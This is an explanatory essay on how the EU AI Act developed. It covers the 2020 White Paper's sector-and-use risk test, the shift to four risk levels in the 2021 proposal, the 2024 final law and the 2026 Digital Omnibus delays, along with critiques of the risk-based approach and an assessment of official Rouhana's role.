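*Developing the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Ide-Kostic, 2024) traces the law to Ursula von der Leyen, who had promised AI legislation within her first 100 days as Commission president. She took office in December 2019. On 19 February 2020 the Commission instead published a White Paper, which set out policy options for public comment.

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) has two main parts. The "ecosystem of excellence" consists of measures to promote AI, such as research centres, training and help for small companies. The "ecosystem of trust" outlines possible rules.

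EU laws on product safety, discrimination and data protection already applied to AI, but the Commission saw gaps in them. When nobody can see how a system reached a decision, it is hard to prove that the decision broke the law. General safety law covered products but not services, and it focused on risks present when a product went on sale, although software can change afterwards. Several member states were also considering their own AI laws, which could have left companies with different rules in each country. The Commission concluded that a new law "may be needed".

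The White Paper favoured a risk-based approach, in which legal duties become stricter as the risk from a use of AI rises. High-risk applications would have to meet mandatory requirements, and everything else would remain under existing law, with a voluntary quality label available. An application would normally count as high-risk only if both the sector and the particular use were risky. The law would list the risky sectors, such as healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector.

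The Commission's own example is a program that schedules hospital appointments. It meets the sector condition because healthcare would be on the list. But its use is not risky enough to make it high-risk, because a fault would normally cause nothing worse than mixed-up appointments. Software that looks for tumours on scans would probably meet both conditions, because a mistake could lead to a patient's death.

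The test works less well for a program that ranks job applicants for a supermarket chain. Retail was not among the sectors the Commission mentioned, so the program could have fallen outside the new rules however unfairly it treated applicants. The Commission dealt with this by making exceptions for recruitment and for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. AI used for either purpose would always be high-risk. Two of the most controversial uses of AI therefore needed exceptions, which suggests that the sector was a poor guide to risk.

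### Objections to the sector test

Companies, organisations and individuals sent the Commission 1,215 responses to its consultation on the White Paper. According to the Commission's summary, 42% of respondents wanted a new law on AI, another 33% thought existing laws might need changing, and only 3% considered current law sufficient. They were more divided on whether compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk applications, with 43% agreeing and 30% expressing doubts. Because respondents chose to take part, the figures are weak evidence of what the public thought.

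Critics objected to the high-risk definition for different reasons. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and other groups, asked the Commission to revise it, according to Agence Europe's *EESC recommends that definition of risk related to artificial intelligence be reviewed*. The German think tank cep supported sparing low-risk applications from strict rules, but objected in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that companies could not tell when a risk counted as "significant".

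By the October assembly, few people defended the sector condition. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor at the University of Vienna, told the plenary that personal pricing or the allocation of university places could do the same harm in any sector. *Second European AI Alliance Assembly* (2020), the European Commission's official event report, records similar objections from Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS, Eirini Zafeiratou of Amazon and the AI researcher Francesca Rossi. Iban García del Blanco, a member of the European Parliament, said Parliament preferred a definition that considered the specific use and the severity of possible harm as well as the sector.

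Wendehorst also separated physical risks from social ones. Lawmakers have long experience with machines that injure people, and she thought they could adapt existing safety rules to cover AI. In her view, discrimination, manipulation and total surveillance by AI needed new criteria. Renda added that developers can test for many safety problems in a laboratory but cannot anticipate social harm in the same way.

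In an online poll, most of the audience members who voted opposed limiting regulation to high-risk AI. Most also thought that software that chooses candidates for job interviews was high-risk. The report gives no vote totals.

### What Rouhana said in October 2020

About 1,900 people followed the assembly online. Rouhana spoke last, after Dragoş Tudorache, who chaired the European Parliament's special committee on AI. The event report misspells his name as "Rouhanda", so the passage is easy to miss in a search.

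According to the summary, he agreed that Europe had to preserve its values and build them into its economy and society. He said AI could improve public services, health and the environment, and help the economy grow, and that the pandemic had shown how large these opportunities were. He said the Commission's budget was helping to pay for computing capacity, infrastructure and common data sets, and for testing and deploying AI. He called it crucial to find a way to promote innovation while making sure that AI helped put European values into practice.

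Almost anyone at the assembly could have agreed with that. The summary does not mention the White Paper's high-risk test, which speakers had criticised that day, or the workshops on facial recognition, liability and conformity assessment (checking that a product meets legal requirements). It also leaves open what he would have done when innovation and European values conflicted.

Viola, his superior, had been more specific. Opening the session on the ecosystem of trust, he said regulation was necessary because it provides legal certainty. He described a pyramid of AI applications, with no risk at the bottom, some risk in the middle and high risk at the top. He also thought people, not machines, should decide who gets a job or a school place.

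The note-taker was therefore willing to record views on regulation, so Rouhana probably said little about it. But one paragraph of notes could easily omit a sentence or two, and a closing speech at a public event is a poor place to settle a disputed definition. No interview, parliamentary hearing or other conference report from 2018 to 2021 has turned up in which he discusses the risk-based approach directly.

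### From two categories to four

That autumn, DG CONNECT's staff were already working with the main features of the law. Slides by one of its officials, Scalzo (2021), still contain an internal comment dated 24 November 2020. It lists a "horizontal" regulation (one covering all sectors), a risk-based approach, requirements on safety and fundamental rights, and revised laws for particular sectors.

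The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It had dropped the two-part test and sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk. Mazzini (2021), in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, presented them in a webinar eight days later:

| Level of risk | Example | What the proposal required |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring | A ban |
| High | Recruitment software, medical devices | Compliance with set requirements and an assessment before sale |
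| Transparency | Chatbots that people might take for humans | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal or none | Spam filters | Nothing new |

A system could fall into more than one category. A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for example, would have to meet the high-risk requirements and also make clear that it was a machine.

A system could become high-risk in two ways. It could be a safety component of a product that EU law already regulated, such as a machine or a medical device, or its purpose could appear on a list of specific uses in areas such as education, employment and policing. The supermarket's recruitment program was now high-risk because of what it did, and needed no exception. The hospital's scheduling program remained outside the high-risk rules. The list was still arranged by area, but a company no longer had to belong to a risky sector for its software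 to count as high-risk.

The bans were also new. The White Paper had treated remote biometric identification as high-risk and called for a public debate about when it might be justified. The proposal banned the police from using it live in public places, with exceptions. It also prohibited social scoring by public authorities, one of the red lines that Metzinger had failed to get into the expert group's ethics guidelines.

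The group had more direct influence on the high-risk requirements. In the White Paper, the Commission had cited the group's guidelines as a basis for rules on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. All of these reappeared in the proposal. They match four of the group's seven requirements fairly closely, those on oversight, robustness, data and transparency. Another of the seven, societal and environmental well-being, is much harder to check before a product goes on sale, and the proposal left it to voluntary codes of conduct.

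Bonefeld-Dahl, a member of the group, welcomed the risk-based approach as one the group had recommended. But DIGITALEUROPE's *New AI rules must be streamlined* (2021) also questioned whether the requirements were simple and clear enough.

### Which stages fell within his time in office?

Rouhana was Deputy Director-General when the Commission published its 2018 strategy, received the ethics guidelines, wrote the White Paper and held the consultation. He still held that post in October 2020, when experts were publicly criticising the sector test, so at least some of the work on replacing the test probably took place while he was responsible for AI.

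Rouhana had probably left by the time the proposal came out in April 2021, though he may have seen a nearly final draft. Sioli presented the proposal at a CEPS webinar two days after its publication. *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Sioli, 2021) lists reasons for regulating that include the opacity and unpredictability of AI systems, risks to safety and fundamental rights, and the danger of fragmented rules. No document shows what Rouhana contributed to the text, or that he took part in the later negotiations between Parliament and the Council.

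### What the 2024 law added

The largest addition was a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Commission had based its proposed rules on what a system is used for, an approach that is difficult to apply to a model that can write a poem, screen job applicants or help with a chemistry experiment. Parliament and the Council therefore required the companies that develop these models to document how the models work, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as serious harm to public safety, and report serious incidents.

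The Act now regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The White Paper had nothing comparable on general-purpose models.

The EU published the final text on 12 July 2024. It contained eight bans, including some the Commission had not proposed, such as one on emotion recognition at work and in schools. The EU has since added a ninth, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

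### Why the high-risk rules are late

That ninth ban came with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

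The main dates are now:

- 2 February 2025: the original eight bans
- 2 August 2025: duties for general-purpose models
- 2 August 2026: most other rules
- 2 December 2026: the ninth ban
- 2 December 2027: rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software
- 2 August 2028: rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products

The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which announced the final vote, presents the delay as a way to give companies more legal certainty. The amendments also stop the Act from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission can add requirements for AI in machines under the separate machinery regulation.

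One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, but engineers need standards for how to measure this. A company that follows an official EU standard is also legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published their first such standard for the Act, on quality management, only in October 2026.

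The problem was foreseeable. Patrick Bezombes, who worked on AI for those standards bodies, spoke at the 2020 assembly hours before Rouhana's address. He said that a standard on an immature topic could take five to eight years, and that explainability, for example, still needed research. Explainability means making a system's decisions understandable to people.

### Too strict or too weak?

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, argued in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that much of the Act is not really based on risk. Regulators would normally weigh a technology's risks against its benefits and look for evidence of how often harm occurs. The Act instead relies largely on fixed categories, and Ebers thinks this leads to over-regulation. For example, recruitment software faces the same requirements whether it treats applicants more or less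 fairly than a human manager would.

One reply is that fixed categories let companies know in advance which rules apply to them. The high-risk requirements are also partly meant to make companies test their software, since nobody can tell whether it is fairer than a manager without testing it. The final law doesn't treat a system in a listed area as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow administrative task. Ebers himself thought that guidelines and standards could correct many of the faults without a new law.

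Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, is less optimistic. She considers the requirements for high-risk systems excessive and the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". A company that found the requirements too heavy in 2024 will still face most of them in 2027.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now objected to the risk-based approach from the opposite side. In *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, published two months before the Commission's proposal, he and two colleagues argued that fundamental rights should not be balanced against innovation. They wanted developers and users of AI to show, through a compulsory human rights impact assessment, that their systems would not violate people's rights. A risk-based law exempts systems in its low-risk categories from most of this scrutiny.

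The Act's bans do apply however useful a system might be, and public bodies and some companies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. Data protection and equality law also cover AI at every level of risk. But people cannot enforce those rights without knowing how a system treated them, and the Commission had given the difficulty of finding out as a reason for a new law. Leufer's objection is therefore strongest for systems just outside the high-risk list, whose developers have no duty under the Act to keep the records that would show what went wrong.
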